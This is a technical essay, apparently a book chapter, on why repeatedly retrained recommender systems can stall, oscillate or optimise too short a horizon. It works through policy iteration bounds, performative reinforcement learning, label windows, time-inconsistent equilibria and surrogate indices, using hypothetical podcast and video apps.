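### How much a small error can cost

No model is exact, so it matters how far errors can push the loop from the best policy. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis proved the standard bound in the 1990s. If every value estimate is within ε of the truth, then in the long run

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The loss is the gap in return between the current policy and the optimal one, in the worst state.

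The formula comes from three steps:

1. A model may overrate the state that follows one item by ε and underrate the state that follows another by ε. After discounting, the item it picks can be up to 2γε worse than the best one.
2. Repeating this mistake in every period costs up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is also the most that one greedy update can lower the return.
3. The next round inherits the remaining gap, shrunk by γ, and adds a new loss of the same size. Over many rounds, these losses add up to the first round's loss divided by 1 − γ.

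The bound is 40ε when γ is 0.8, roughly Meta's discount factor, and 4,900ε when γ is 0.98. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) gives a similar bound for error in the Q-values themselves, which is where the error would be in most recommenders. That bound is 50ε when γ is 0.8 and 5,000ε when γ is 0.98.

Suppose ε is one minute. With a discount factor of 0.8, the possible loss of 40 minutes is equivalent to 8 minutes a day. With a factor of 0.98, the possible loss of 4,900 minutes is equivalent to 98 minutes a day, which is more than most people listen, so the bound guarantees nothing. One minute would also be a very small error when predicting 60-day totals, which had a standard deviation of 1,200 minutes in the true-crime example.

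*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) confirms that the constant in the bound is tight, so the loss is this large on some problems. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, says that experimental results are usually better than the bound, but still considers it "far from reassuring". If the policies converge to a single policy, a much smaller bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) applies, which is 8ε at γ = 0.8 and 98ε at γ = 0.98.

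With an approximate model, the loop may never settle on one policy. Each policy leads to one set of fitted values, and those values determine the next policy. If the values were exact, an optimal policy would lead back to itself. When they are approximate, every policy may lead to a different one, in which case the loop must eventually cycle because there are finitely many policies.

Tetris shows how much this can hurt performance. Policy iteration with bootstrapped estimates, using 22 features of the board, reached average scores of a few thousand. A random search over the weights of the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000, so the features allowed a far better policy than the one policy iteration found. Bertsekas thinks oscillation between poor policies is the likely reason.

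One remedy is to sort states into groups in advance and give each group a single value. With the right method of fitting those values, the policy is certain to settle, but the model can no longer distinguish users in the same group. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) constrains the estimates instead. Each new estimate must be at least as high as the last one, and low enough that a further evaluation update wouldn't reduce it. The estimates then never exceed the true values. A new policy may still do worse than the old one, but its return can't drop below a lower bound that never decreases. But the constraints must hold for every state and item, and engineers can't check that from a large platform's logs.

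### Small steps

A company can also limit the damage by changing its policy only a little in each round. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, call this conservative policy iteration. For each recommendation, the system uses the new greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. They prove that

$$\text{improvement} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

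where improvement means extra reward per period. A is the average advantage of the new policy's choices across the states that the old policy visits, and m is the largest advantage or disadvantage in any single state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty grows roughly with α². A small enough step therefore helps whenever the new choices are better on average, even if some of them are worse. A full greedy step has no such guarantee unless the new choice is at least as good in every state.

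The penalty exists because the new policy changes which states users are in. In the app that can't detect weariness, suppose the current policy shows only solid items and the greedy update would switch everyone to bait. If the app shows bait with probability p, it gets 6 + p − 3p² minutes of listening a period. Switching fully to bait lowers listening from 6 minutes to 4, but showing bait a tenth of the time raises it to 6.07.

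This differs from releasing the new policy to a tenth of users. Those users would get bait every time and listen for 4 minutes, which would lower the overall average to 5.8 minutes. A staged release is still useful, because a long enough A/B test would reveal the loss before the company switched everyone.

The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are extremely small. Suppose nobody can listen for more than 120 minutes a day, γ is 0.98, and a single choice by the new policy adds 60 minutes to the return on average. Kakade and Langford's safe value of α is 0.00005, so the new policy would make one recommendation in 20,000. Their limit on the number of rounds is 72R²/ε², where R is the largest reward and ε is the accuracy of the greedy step. If ε is a tenth of R, the limit is 7,200 rounds, or 1,200 years at six rounds a year. Larger steps may well work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover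 them.

Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, shows that the conservative method can have an arbitrarily better guarantee than the greedy one but takes exponentially more rounds. Keeping the old policies and running them in reverse order gives most of the benefit without the delay. A user's next recommendation comes from the newest policy, the one after that from its predecessor, and so on. This order matches the assumption each policy was trained on, that the older ones would follow it. The company has to store and serve all its past policies, but cycling through only the last six still reduces one factor in the error bound from 2,500 to about 440 when γ is 0.98.

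Meta's version of a small step is to limit the Q-value's contribution to the blended score, which Xu and colleagues kept below 8 per cent. This differs from using the new policy for 8 per cent of recommendations, because when two advertisements have almost equal auction scores, even a tiny contribution can change the choice for every user in that state. Kakade and Langford's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over.

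### Two teams that update at once

So far we have assumed that one policy controls everything the user sees. In a large app, separate teams improve separate parts. The earlier example of the banner and the search page showed how this process can get stuck. If the teams launch their changes at the same time, the overall policy can also get worse.

Suppose one team controls phone notifications and another controls email. Each is considering a daily reminder, with these effects on listening:

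| Daily reminders | Minutes a day |
|---|---:|
| None | 20 |
| Notification only | 22 |
| Email only | 22 |
| Both | 15 |

Each team tests its reminder while the other sends none, and finds that it raises listening from 20 minutes to 22. Both launch, and listening falls to 15 minutes because users find two reminders annoying. In the next round, each team estimates that stopping its own reminder would raise listening from 15 minutes to 22. Both stop, and listening returns to 20. If they keep retraining at the same time, listening will alternate between 20 and 15 minutes.

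The policy improvement theorem doesn't prevent this, because nobody has estimated the value of sending both reminders. Each team estimates its Q-values as if the other team will follow its old policy that day. If the teams take turns updating, the first adds a reminder, the second finds that another would do harm, and listening stays at 22. The teams can also update together if the email system's state records whether the user has had a notification that day. The email decision then comes after the notification, in a different state, and the theorem applies again.

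Small steps help here as well. If each team sends its reminder independently with probability p, average listening is 20 + 4p − 9p² minutes. This is more than the 20 minutes without reminders as long as p is below about 0.44, and it is highest when p is about 0.22.

### When the environment responds to the policy

For the email team, notifications are part of the environment, and they change after each launch. Audiences, creators and advertisers can also respond to a recommender's policy. Performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers models whose deployment changes the data they will later learn from. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that is the best for the data it produces, even though another model would have produced better data and done better overall.

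Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the corresponding definition for sequences of decisions. Let M(π) be the environment that results from deploying policy π, and let $V_M(\pi)$ be the return of π in environment M. A stable policy and a truly optimal one satisfy different conditions:

$$\pi_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi_{\text{stable}})}(\pi') \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{best}} \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi')}(\pi')$$

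A policy is stable if no alternative would do better in the environment that the policy produced, whereas finding the optimal policy requires judging each alternative in the environment that it would itself produce.

For example, suppose a video app can promote either documentaries or short clips, and creators make more and better videos of whichever kind it promotes. A single recommendation then brings these minutes of watching:

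| Policy in use | If the app shows a clip | If the app shows a documentary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documentaries for everyone | 32 | 30 |
| Clips for everyone | 20 | 15 |

While the app promotes documentaries, a rare clip does slightly better because it is novel. An experiment on 1 per cent of users would measure that advantage correctly. The next model therefore shows clips to everyone, the novelty wears off, and good documentaries become scarce. Clips now get 20 minutes and documentaries 15, so retraining keeps favouring clips and the app stays at 20 minutes, down from 30.

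One premise of policy iteration separates it from this result. It assumes that, for a given state and item, the probabilities of each reward and next state are the same whatever policy the company deploys:

$$P_{\pi}(r,s' \mid s,a) = P(r,s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The policy may change the data by moving users into different states, as bait does when it makes them weary. Q-values already account for such changes, as long as the app records the relevant state. In the documentary example, by contrast, the same user in the same state responds differently to the same item because the policy for everyone else has changed. If the premise holds, there is only one environment, so a stable policy, meaning one that is greedy on its own Q-values, is the best one. Otherwise, it is optimal only in the environment it has created.

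Most research on performative reinforcement learning looks for stable policies. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which in each round solves the whole decision problem for the environment that the last policy produced. Its objective penalises policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. A greedy recommender makes only one policy improvement per round and has no such penalty, so convergence proofs for the standard procedure don't directly apply to it.

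Those proofs also generally require the environment to respond only mildly to changes in policy, which is hard to verify. Mandal drops that requirement and lets the system choose at random among several policies. The system can then always achieve a weak kind of stability, in which no alternative policy makes better choices on average across the states that the deployed policies visit. Full stability also compares alternatives across the states that they would reach themselves, and Mandal constructs a case in which no mixture of policies comes close to it. In performative prediction, by contrast, random mixtures can reach full stability without any condition on how the environment responds.

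Similar results exist for several learners that affect one another's data, as the teams in an app do. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes conditions under which repeated retraining leads them all to a single stable equilibrium. The two reminder teams don't meet those conditions, because either team could end up sending the only reminder and both outcomes are stable.

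*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the best policy instead of a stable one, and its method accounts for how the environment changes with the policy. In the documentary example, the company would have to learn what creators do under each policy. It could run the two policies in separate countries, long enough for creators in each to adapt.

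## How far ahead a retrained recommender optimises

A recommender's reach is how far into the future it counts rewards when choosing what to recommend. Its planning depth is how many successive decisions retraining has fitted to one another. A recommender can have a long reach and little planning depth, even with exact Q-values and users who respond the same way under every policy. For example, a ranker with a 60-day label counts listening eight weeks away on the day it launches, but it may need several rounds of retraining before it recommends three items in a row that increase listening only if all three are recommended.

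### A habit that takes three steps to build

In a hypothetical app, a user's listening habit has four levels, from 0 to 3. Each period, the app shows either a clip or a builder, such as an episode of a slow serial. At levels 0 to 2, a clip brings 1 minute of listening and resets the habit to 0, while a builder brings no immediate listening but raises the habit by one level. At level 3, the user listens for 20 minutes whatever the app shows, then returns to level 0. Showing only builders brings 20 minutes every four periods, an average of 5 minutes per period, compared with 1 minute per period from showing only clips.

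The first policy shows clips at every level. The app also tries builders on a few users, often enough to supply data for every level but too rarely to affect the average labels. With a γ of 0.9 and full discounted returns as labels, the Q-values are:

| Policy in use | Level 0: clip / builder | Level 1: clip / builder | Level 2: clip / builder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clips at every level | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 26.1 |
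| Builder at level 2 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 23.5 | 10 / 26.1 |
| Builder at levels 1 and 2 | 10 / 21.1 | 10 / 23.5 | 10 / 26.1 |
| Builder at every level | 39.2 / 42.4 | 39.2 / 47.1 | 39.2 / 52.3 |

After the first round, the app shows a builder at level 2. The second round adds level 1 and the third adds level 0, so the loop learns the sequence backwards, as it did with the language course. At six rounds a year, the three rounds take half a year.

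The label's reach is the same in every row. Even in the first round, it would give a reward three periods away a weight of 0.73. But after a builder at level 0, the incumbent policy shows a clip at level 1, so the 20-minute reward never occurs. The rounds differ in how many later choices support the current one.

The policy improvement theorem gives planning depth a more exact meaning. After one round with exact Q-values, the return is at least what the app would get by making the best single choice and then going back to the original policy. The second round improves on that policy, so its return is at least that of the best two choices followed by the original policy. After k rounds,

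$$V^{\pi_k}(s) \ge \max\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V^{\pi_0}(s_k)\right]$$

where the maximum is over all ways of making the first k choices, including ways that react to the user. This is only a minimum. Three builders followed by clips for ever are worth 21.1 minutes to the app from level 0, but the policy after three rounds is worth 42.4, because it builds the habit again each time it resets.

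### Retraining doesn't lengthen a label

Suppose the engineers use a label that adds up listening in the current period and the next, without discounting. At level 2 a builder scores 0 + 20 = 20 and a clip scores 2, so after the first round the app shows the builder there. At level 1 a clip also scores 2, but a builder scores 0 + 1 = 1, because the incumbent policy follows it with a clip. Once the app shows builders at level 2, the score of a builder at level 1 falls to 0, since the 20 minutes come one period too late to count. More rounds don't change the policy. Apart from the few users in the trials, everyone stays at level 0, watches clips and listens for 1 minute a period.

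With a three-period label, the app learns to show builders only at levels 1 and 2, which doesn't help users at level 0. With four periods, the label for a builder at level 0 can include the 20 minutes, and the app reaches the best policy after three rounds. The app therefore needs both a window of at least four periods and at least three rounds.

### How bootstrapping carries value back

Bootstrapped labels are an exception, because refitting the model can make them account for rewards further ahead. Suppose the engineers start with predictions of zero and repeatedly refit the model to one log that contains every item at every level. Each label is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest prediction for the next state. After the first refit, the model predicts that level 3 is worth 20 minutes. After the second, it predicts a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18 for a builder at level 2. The third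 refit gives a builder at level 1 a value of 16.2, and the fourth gives a builder at level 0 a value of 14.6, compared with 3.4 for a clip. The value of the 20 minutes moves back one level per refit, and the engineers can do all four refits before deploying anything.

These labels assume the best next item, as in Q-learning. If the label instead uses the incumbent policy's next item, as in SARSA, refitting carries value back only along the path that this policy takes. If the policy shows clips at every level, a builder at level 1 is followed by a clip at level 2, so the builder's value settles at 9, just below the clip's 10, however often the engineers refit. To plan further ahead, they must first deploy a policy that shows builders at level 2. With SARSA, refits therefore extend how far back value is carried, but planning depth grows only when the policy changes.

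De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, turn this step-by-step growth into a method. One model predicts the reward over one period. A second predicts it over two periods, using the immediate reward plus the first model's prediction as its label, and so on up to H periods. No model ever trains on its own predictions, which removes the feedback that can make ordinary bootstrapping unstable. They also bound the difference between an H-period value and the full discounted return:

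$$\left|V_H^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \gamma^H\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.983, a value that covers 60 days can leave out up to 36 per cent of the largest possible return, while one that covers 365 days can leave out at most about 0.2 per cent.

When their method also chooses items, each horizon has its own greedy policy. A 60-day prediction estimates engagement if a 59-day policy chooses tomorrow's item, a 58-day policy chooses the next day's, and so on. An ordinary 60-day label instead measures engagement when the incumbent policy makes all the later choices, and that policy's horizon doesn't shrink as the 60 days pass.

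### Other measures called a horizon

Researchers usually describe how far ahead a reinforcement learner looks by the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 59 days for a γ of 0.983. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses ln(1/2)/ln γ, the time that covers half of the total discount weight, which is 40 days for the same γ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the time that covers all but a chosen fraction of the weight, which is 175 days if the fraction is 5 per cent.

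All three figures describe reach only for a system that discounts. A greedy ranker with a 60-day label applies a discount factor of zero on top of the label, so its discount horizon is a single recommendation even though its reach is 60 days. Nor can planning depth be inferred from the discount horizon, since γ was 0.9 throughout the habit example.

| Measure | What determines it | In the examples |
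|---|---|---|
| Reach | The label, and any discounting | 60 days for the podcast ranker |
| Planning depth | How often the policy has improved on its predecessor | 3 after three rounds in the habit app |
| Discount horizon | γ alone | 59 days at 0.983 |
| Effective horizon, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it | The problem and the policy used to explore it | Short if a little lookahead and a few random trials are enough to find the best choice |

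The last row's name makes it easy to confuse with the others. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" to mean how much lookahead a problem needs. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learners that explore at random master some games and fail at others. They assembled 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, the Procgen game collection and simple grid worlds. They calculated exact Q-values by listing every state, which meant tens of millions of states in the largest problems.

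The researchers found that in about two-thirds of the problems they studied, a player can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that picks every action at random, so one step of policy improvement on random play is enough. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 problems with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

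To turn this observation into a measure, they analysed an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one with m random playthroughs, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. It then moves on a step and repeats the search. If there are A possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

$$k + \log_A m$$

that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Here k measures how far it has to search systematically, and m how much data it needs to tell close options apart.

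This measure predicted the difficulty of the problems quite well. Estimates based on it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, and 0.74 for DQN, another common algorithm. The best earlier measure, which used the "effective planning window", had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. That window is how far ahead a player must count rewards to choose correctly, which is close to the reach a problem requires.

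The reach a task requires can differ greatly from its effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a game in which every correct move earns a point, but the player receives all the points at the end. This requires a reach as long as the whole game. The effective horizon is still short, because random playthroughs continue to the end, where the total includes any point earned by the first move.

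The habit app also has the one-step property. If the app chose between clips and builders at random, a builder would have the higher Q-value at every level, though only by 15.7 to 14.7 at level 0. Choosing greedily on those values reaches the best policy in one round instead of three. The users who supply the data must get random items throughout the label period, because one random item followed by the incumbent's clips gives the Q-values in the first row of the habit table. Less exploration can also help. If the app tried builders on more than about 7 per cent of users in every period, and the labels included the results of those repeated trials, it would learn in the first round to show builders at level 1 as well as level 2.

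The property also holds in many games with chance events. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, gave each game a 25 per cent chance of repeating the player's last action. In more than half of the games, one greedy step on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. They also built a learner that uses only random exploration and a few refits. It solved 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those on which both failed.

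These results are consistent with the large gain from a single improvement in the YouTube simulation, but they are weak evidence about real recommenders. The games last at most 200 steps, and a bad move in a simulator has no real consequences. A company also starts from a carefully tuned policy, which may keep users away from the states that lead to something better, as the clips do.

### Short windows that never settle

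In the habit example, a short window makes the loop stop too early. It can also prevent the loop from stopping at all. In the fresh-and-weary app, bait brings more minutes now but leaves users weary, and a solid item keeps them fresh or lets them recover. With exact labels that add up two periods of listening, the rounds go as follows:

| Policy in use | Fresh user: bait / solid | Weary user: bait / solid | Next policy |
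|---|---:|---:|---|
| Bait to everyone | 14 / 16 | 8 / 13 | Solid to everyone |
| Solid to everyone | 13 / 12 | 7 / 9 | Bait if fresh, solid if weary |
| Bait if fresh, solid if weary | 13 / 16 | 7 / 13 | Solid to everyone |

The app reaches the best policy after two rounds, abandons it in the third, and then alternates between 6.5 and 6 minutes a period. The reason is in the last row. If the app shows a fresh user a solid item today, the incumbent policy will show bait tomorrow, for a total of 6 + 10 = 16 minutes. The recovery that must follow the bait falls outside the window. Showing bait today brings the recovery inside the window, so the total is only 13. The app therefore switches to showing everyone solid items. Under that policy, no bait follows a solid item, so showing bait today looks better again.

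Whatever fixed reward and discount factor policy iteration uses, each round does at least as well as the one before by that standard, so two policies could replace each other repeatedly like this only if they were equally good and the algorithm kept breaking ties differently. The app has no ties, since bait leads by 13 to 12 in one round and trails by 13 to 16 in the next. A two-period label therefore can't be the Q-value for any fixed goal that the rounds are improving.

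The proof of the policy improvement theorem adds departures from the old policy one at a time, and relies on tomorrow's departure improving the same total that today's choice is meant to increase. This assumption fails with a window of H periods, because tomorrow's choice improves a total that begins and ends one day later. That choice may reduce listening within today's window to increase it on a day that today's label leaves out.

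Longer windows don't help in this version of the app. With any even number of periods, the policy swings as before, and with any odd number from three up, it cycles through all three policies. Under the best policy, a fresh user gets bait and solid items alternately, starting with bait. A weary user gets the same sequence one period later, so the two users' sequences never align. Labels covering 60 and 61 periods therefore give different rankings, depending on whether the window ends after a period of bait or of recovery.

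The method of De Asis and colleagues does settle with two periods, because it assumes that tomorrow's item will be the best one for a single period, which is always bait, instead of using the incumbent policy's choice. This assumption gives the values in the first row of the table, so the method shows solid items to everyone and keeps doing so. That policy yields half a minute less per period than the best one.

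### Why long windows usually work

Real users are less regular. Suppose that each change of state happens with a probability of 0.8, so bait leaves one fresh user in five still fresh, and a solid item fails to revive one weary user in five. Under the best policy, let $D_n$ be the extra listening over n periods from a user who starts fresh instead of weary. In the first period the fresh user listens for 10 minutes and the weary one for 3. After that, the first user has a 20 per cent chance of being fresh and the second has an 80 per cent chance, so

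$$D_n = 7 - 0.6\,D_{n-1}, \qquad D_0 = 0$$

The values are 7, 2.8, 5.3, 3.8, 4.7 and so on, closing in on 4.375. With a window of H periods, H − 1 of them come after the current one. For a fresh user, bait gains 4 minutes now and costs 0.8 × $D_{H-1}$ later. For a weary user, a solid item costs 1 minute now and gains 0.8 × $D_{H-1}$ later. The best policy lasts only if both of its choices have positive leads:

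| Window | Lead of bait for a fresh user | Lead of a solid item for a weary user | Does the best policy last? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 periods | −1.60 | 4.60 | No |
| 3 periods | 1.76 | 1.24 | Yes |
| 4 periods | −0.26 | 3.26 | No |
| 5 periods | 0.95 | 2.05 | Yes |
| 6 periods | 0.23 | 2.77 | Yes |
| Very long | 0.50 | 2.50 | Yes |

With any window of five or more periods, a recommender that starts by showing everyone bait reaches the best policy in two rounds and stays there. A three-period window also works, but a four-period window doesn't, so lengthening a window slightly can make the outcome worse.

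The same reasoning applies to more complicated apps. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, set out the two quantities it needs. The gain g is a policy's average reward per period in the long run. The bias b(s) is how much more, or less, the total reward comes to because the user starts in state s rather than in the typical mixture of states. Over many periods, the total reward is approximately

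$$V_n^{\pi}(s) \approx n\,g + b(s)$$

An H-period label consists of the immediate reward and the total over the remaining H − 1 periods:

$$Q_H^{\pi}(s,a) \approx r(s,a) + (H-1)\,g + \mathbb{E}\left[b(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

The middle term is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on the immediate reward plus the bias of the next state. Average-reward policy iteration, a standard method for finding the policy with the highest gain, compares items in the same way, so the loop makes the same choices when the window is long enough. According to *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021), discounted values also lead to these relative values as γ approaches 1, so a discounted learner with γ close to 1 should produce the same ranking as a very long window.

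The approximation relies on the influence of a user's starting state fading over time. In the irregular app, that influence shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each period. In the regular app it never shrinks, which is why even very long windows fail. Dewanto and colleagues note that strictly periodic behaviour can stop the expected reward in a given period from converging, although its average over time still does. Discounting within the window has the same effect as this fading. With a γ of 0.9, even the regular app reaches the best policy for every window of 15 periods or more.

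Whether 60 days is long enough depends on how fast a recommendation's effects fade. If the extra listening from a new habit shrinks by 5 per cent a day, a 60-day label captures 95 per cent of it. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a day, the label captures only 45 per cent, and the ranking will favour items with quicker effects.

The approximation also assumes that the long-run average is the same from every starting state. This holds if users eventually leave for good, because the average is then zero from every state, and the bias is the total listening before they leave. A window much longer than a typical user's stay therefore roughly measures the user's total future listening. But some items may permanently change a user's average. An item that adds a minute a day for life adds about 60 minutes to a 60-day label and 600 to a 600-day label, so in a long enough window it outweighs any one-time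 increase. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) describes the corresponding rule in average-reward policy iteration, which compares actions by long-run average (gain) first and uses bias only to break ties.

A long window doesn't limit how many rounds of retraining the recommender needs before it plans far enough ahead. Zhong and Ye prove that their exponential worst case also holds for average-reward problems, where the policy can go through all those rounds without achieving the best long-run average from any starting state.

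### An equilibrium among successive selves

Economists studied moving windows long before anyone used them in recommenders. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan for the future will still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. If the weight on an event depends on how far away it is, the person will still want to follow the plan only when the weights fall at a constant rate, as they do with a fixed γ. Otherwise the person will later want to change the plan, a conflict Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle". *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 that day over $110 the next.

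A 60-day window that moves forward each day can lead an agent to change its plans, because day 61 has no weight today and full weight tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for any such constant window. They also show that cutting off a steadily discounted sum of rewards does little harm if the cutoff is far enough away, because the discarded rewards have very little weight.

Strotz saw two ways to deal with this conflict. A person can commit in advance, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, or choose the best plan that their later selves will actually carry out. Later economists modelled the second strategy as a game in which each period's self is a separate player. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied this to a country's saving, with successive generations as the players. *Equilibrium policies when preferences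 are time inconsistent* (2008) likewise treats such an equilibrium as the second-best option for someone who can't commit.

The retraining loop fits this game closely. A policy survives retraining on H-period labels, ties aside, if in every state

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+H-1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

Each recommendation is like the move of a different player who cares about the next H periods and can't control later moves. The condition requires that no player would gain by changing their own move while all the others follow π. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players are only a way to describe the mathematics and don't correspond to anything in the software.

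One prediction is that a stable policy may be poor by every player's long-run standards. With two-period labels in the habit app, showing clips at level 0 is an equilibrium. A player at level 0 can't benefit from showing a builder, because the 20 minutes come three periods later. All the players would do better over time if they all showed builders, but none of them gains by switching alone.

Another prediction is that several equilibria may exist and that retraining may reach none of them. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward worth 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. If the agent looks two days ahead and makes a new plan every day, it always plans to collect the reward tomorrow, so it never collects it.

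A retrained recommender wouldn't make quite that mistake, because its labels record what the incumbent policy did the next day. Suppose the reward comes from a one-off invitation to follow a show, which works slightly better the longer the app waits. If the incumbent policy sends invitations at once, the two-day label is higher on every day for waiting than for sending, so the next policy always waits. Under that policy, no invitation follows if the app waits another day, so the label for waiting is zero and the policy after that sends invitations at once again. Retraining keeps alternating between these two policies. The game has exactly two equilibria, one that sends invitations only on odd days and one that sends them only on even days, and the retraining loop reaches neither.

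Players on different days disagree about which of the two equilibria is better. A player on day 1 prefers stopping on even days, which brings 2/3 tomorrow instead of 1/2 now, while a player on day 2 prefers stopping on odd days, which brings 3/4 tomorrow instead of 2/3 now. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) proves that some stopping problems have one equilibrium that is at least as good as every other for all players, but a problem with a two-day window can lack such an equilibrium.

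In the regular fresh-and-weary app with two-period labels, no policy that picks a fixed item for each state is an equilibrium. There is a randomised equilibrium, in which the app shows bait to a quarter of fresh users and solid items to everyone else. The two items then have equal labels for a fresh user, and average listening is 6.2 minutes a period. A loop that always deploys the greedy choice can't stay at this equilibrium, because nothing in the greedy rule makes it split fresh users in that exact proportion.

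Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, show that deliberate randomness can make the rounds converge. They point out that the aim in these problems is an equilibrium and the values needn't rise from round to round, so policy improvement generally fails. They add a bonus for spreading choices over several actions, which makes the policy change smoothly with the predictions instead of switching abruptly to whichever action has the highest predicted value. Under their conditions, policy iteration then converges to an equilibrium, and its distance from that equilibrium shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

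Huang and colleagues' theorem applies to continuous time, so it doesn't cover the app, but a similar change works there. If the app shows each item with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{label}/2}$, retraining on two-period labels settles at showing bait to about 43 per cent of fresh users and 14 per cent of weary ones. Listening then averages about 6.2 minutes a period, which is better than always showing solid items but below the 6.5 that a longer window can achieve in the irregular app.

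The game also predicts that retraining won't correct harms that arrive after the period the label covers. Suppose an item adds 1 minute of listening today but reduces the user's listening by 0.02 minutes a day from day 61 to day 160, or 2 minutes in all. A 60-day label includes the gain but not the loss, so the app shows such an item every day. After 160 days, each day's listening includes 1 extra minute from today's item and a loss of 2 minutes from a hundred earlier ones. The engineers will see total listening fall, but the loss from past items lowers the label of every item the app could show today by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same however many times they retrain.

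## Proxies and A/B tests that bring in longer horizons

A company can account for outcomes that arrive after the label window by training the ranker on early signals that predict them. It can also A/B test whole versions of the recommender and keep the one that brings more people back.

### Forecasting a late outcome from early signals

A proxy, or surrogate, is an early signal that stands in for a late outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size in this way, because survival can take years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several proxies into one forecast. The method needs two sets of data. An older set contains the early signals S, the late outcome Y and background facts X about each person. From it, analysts fit the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given signals and background:

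$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,\right]$$

The newer set comes from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes. Analysts calculate the index for everyone in it and compare the treated group's average with the control group's.

Suppose that in a podcast app's past data, each extra day of listening in a user's first week is associated with 20 more minutes of listening in month six, and each show followed is associated with 50 more. A new ranker adds 0.1 days of first-week listening and 0.02 followed shows per user. The forecast gain in month six is 0.1 × 20 + 0.02 × 50 = 3 minutes per user.

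The forecast is right under three conditions. Nothing but chance and the background facts may determine who gets the treatment, which a randomised test ensures. The relationship between signals and outcome must be the same in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the signals, and that no hidden factor drives both the signals and the outcome. Someone who knows the signals then learns nothing more about the outcome from knowing who had the treatment:

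$$P(Y \mid S, X, W) = P(Y \mid S, X)$$

Here W records whether the person had the treatment. These conditions cannot be tested with the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the risk with advertising. In older data from informative advertisements, people who click often go on to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone overestimates purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index reduces the error.

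They tested the method on nine years of records from a Californian job-training programme. Signals from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from the actual outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a commercial case in which the outcome was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so the benefit in this case came from forecasting revenue over the full 18 months.

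Hidden differences between users can even reverse the sign of a forecast, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose 900,000 of an app's subscribers are very unlikely to cancel and 100,000 are close to cancelling. A new ranker adds 10 minutes of listening for each secure subscriber and removes 5 for each wavering one. Average listening rises by 8.5 minutes, but subscriptions fall because some of the wavering subscribers leave.

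### What the index assumes about later recommendations

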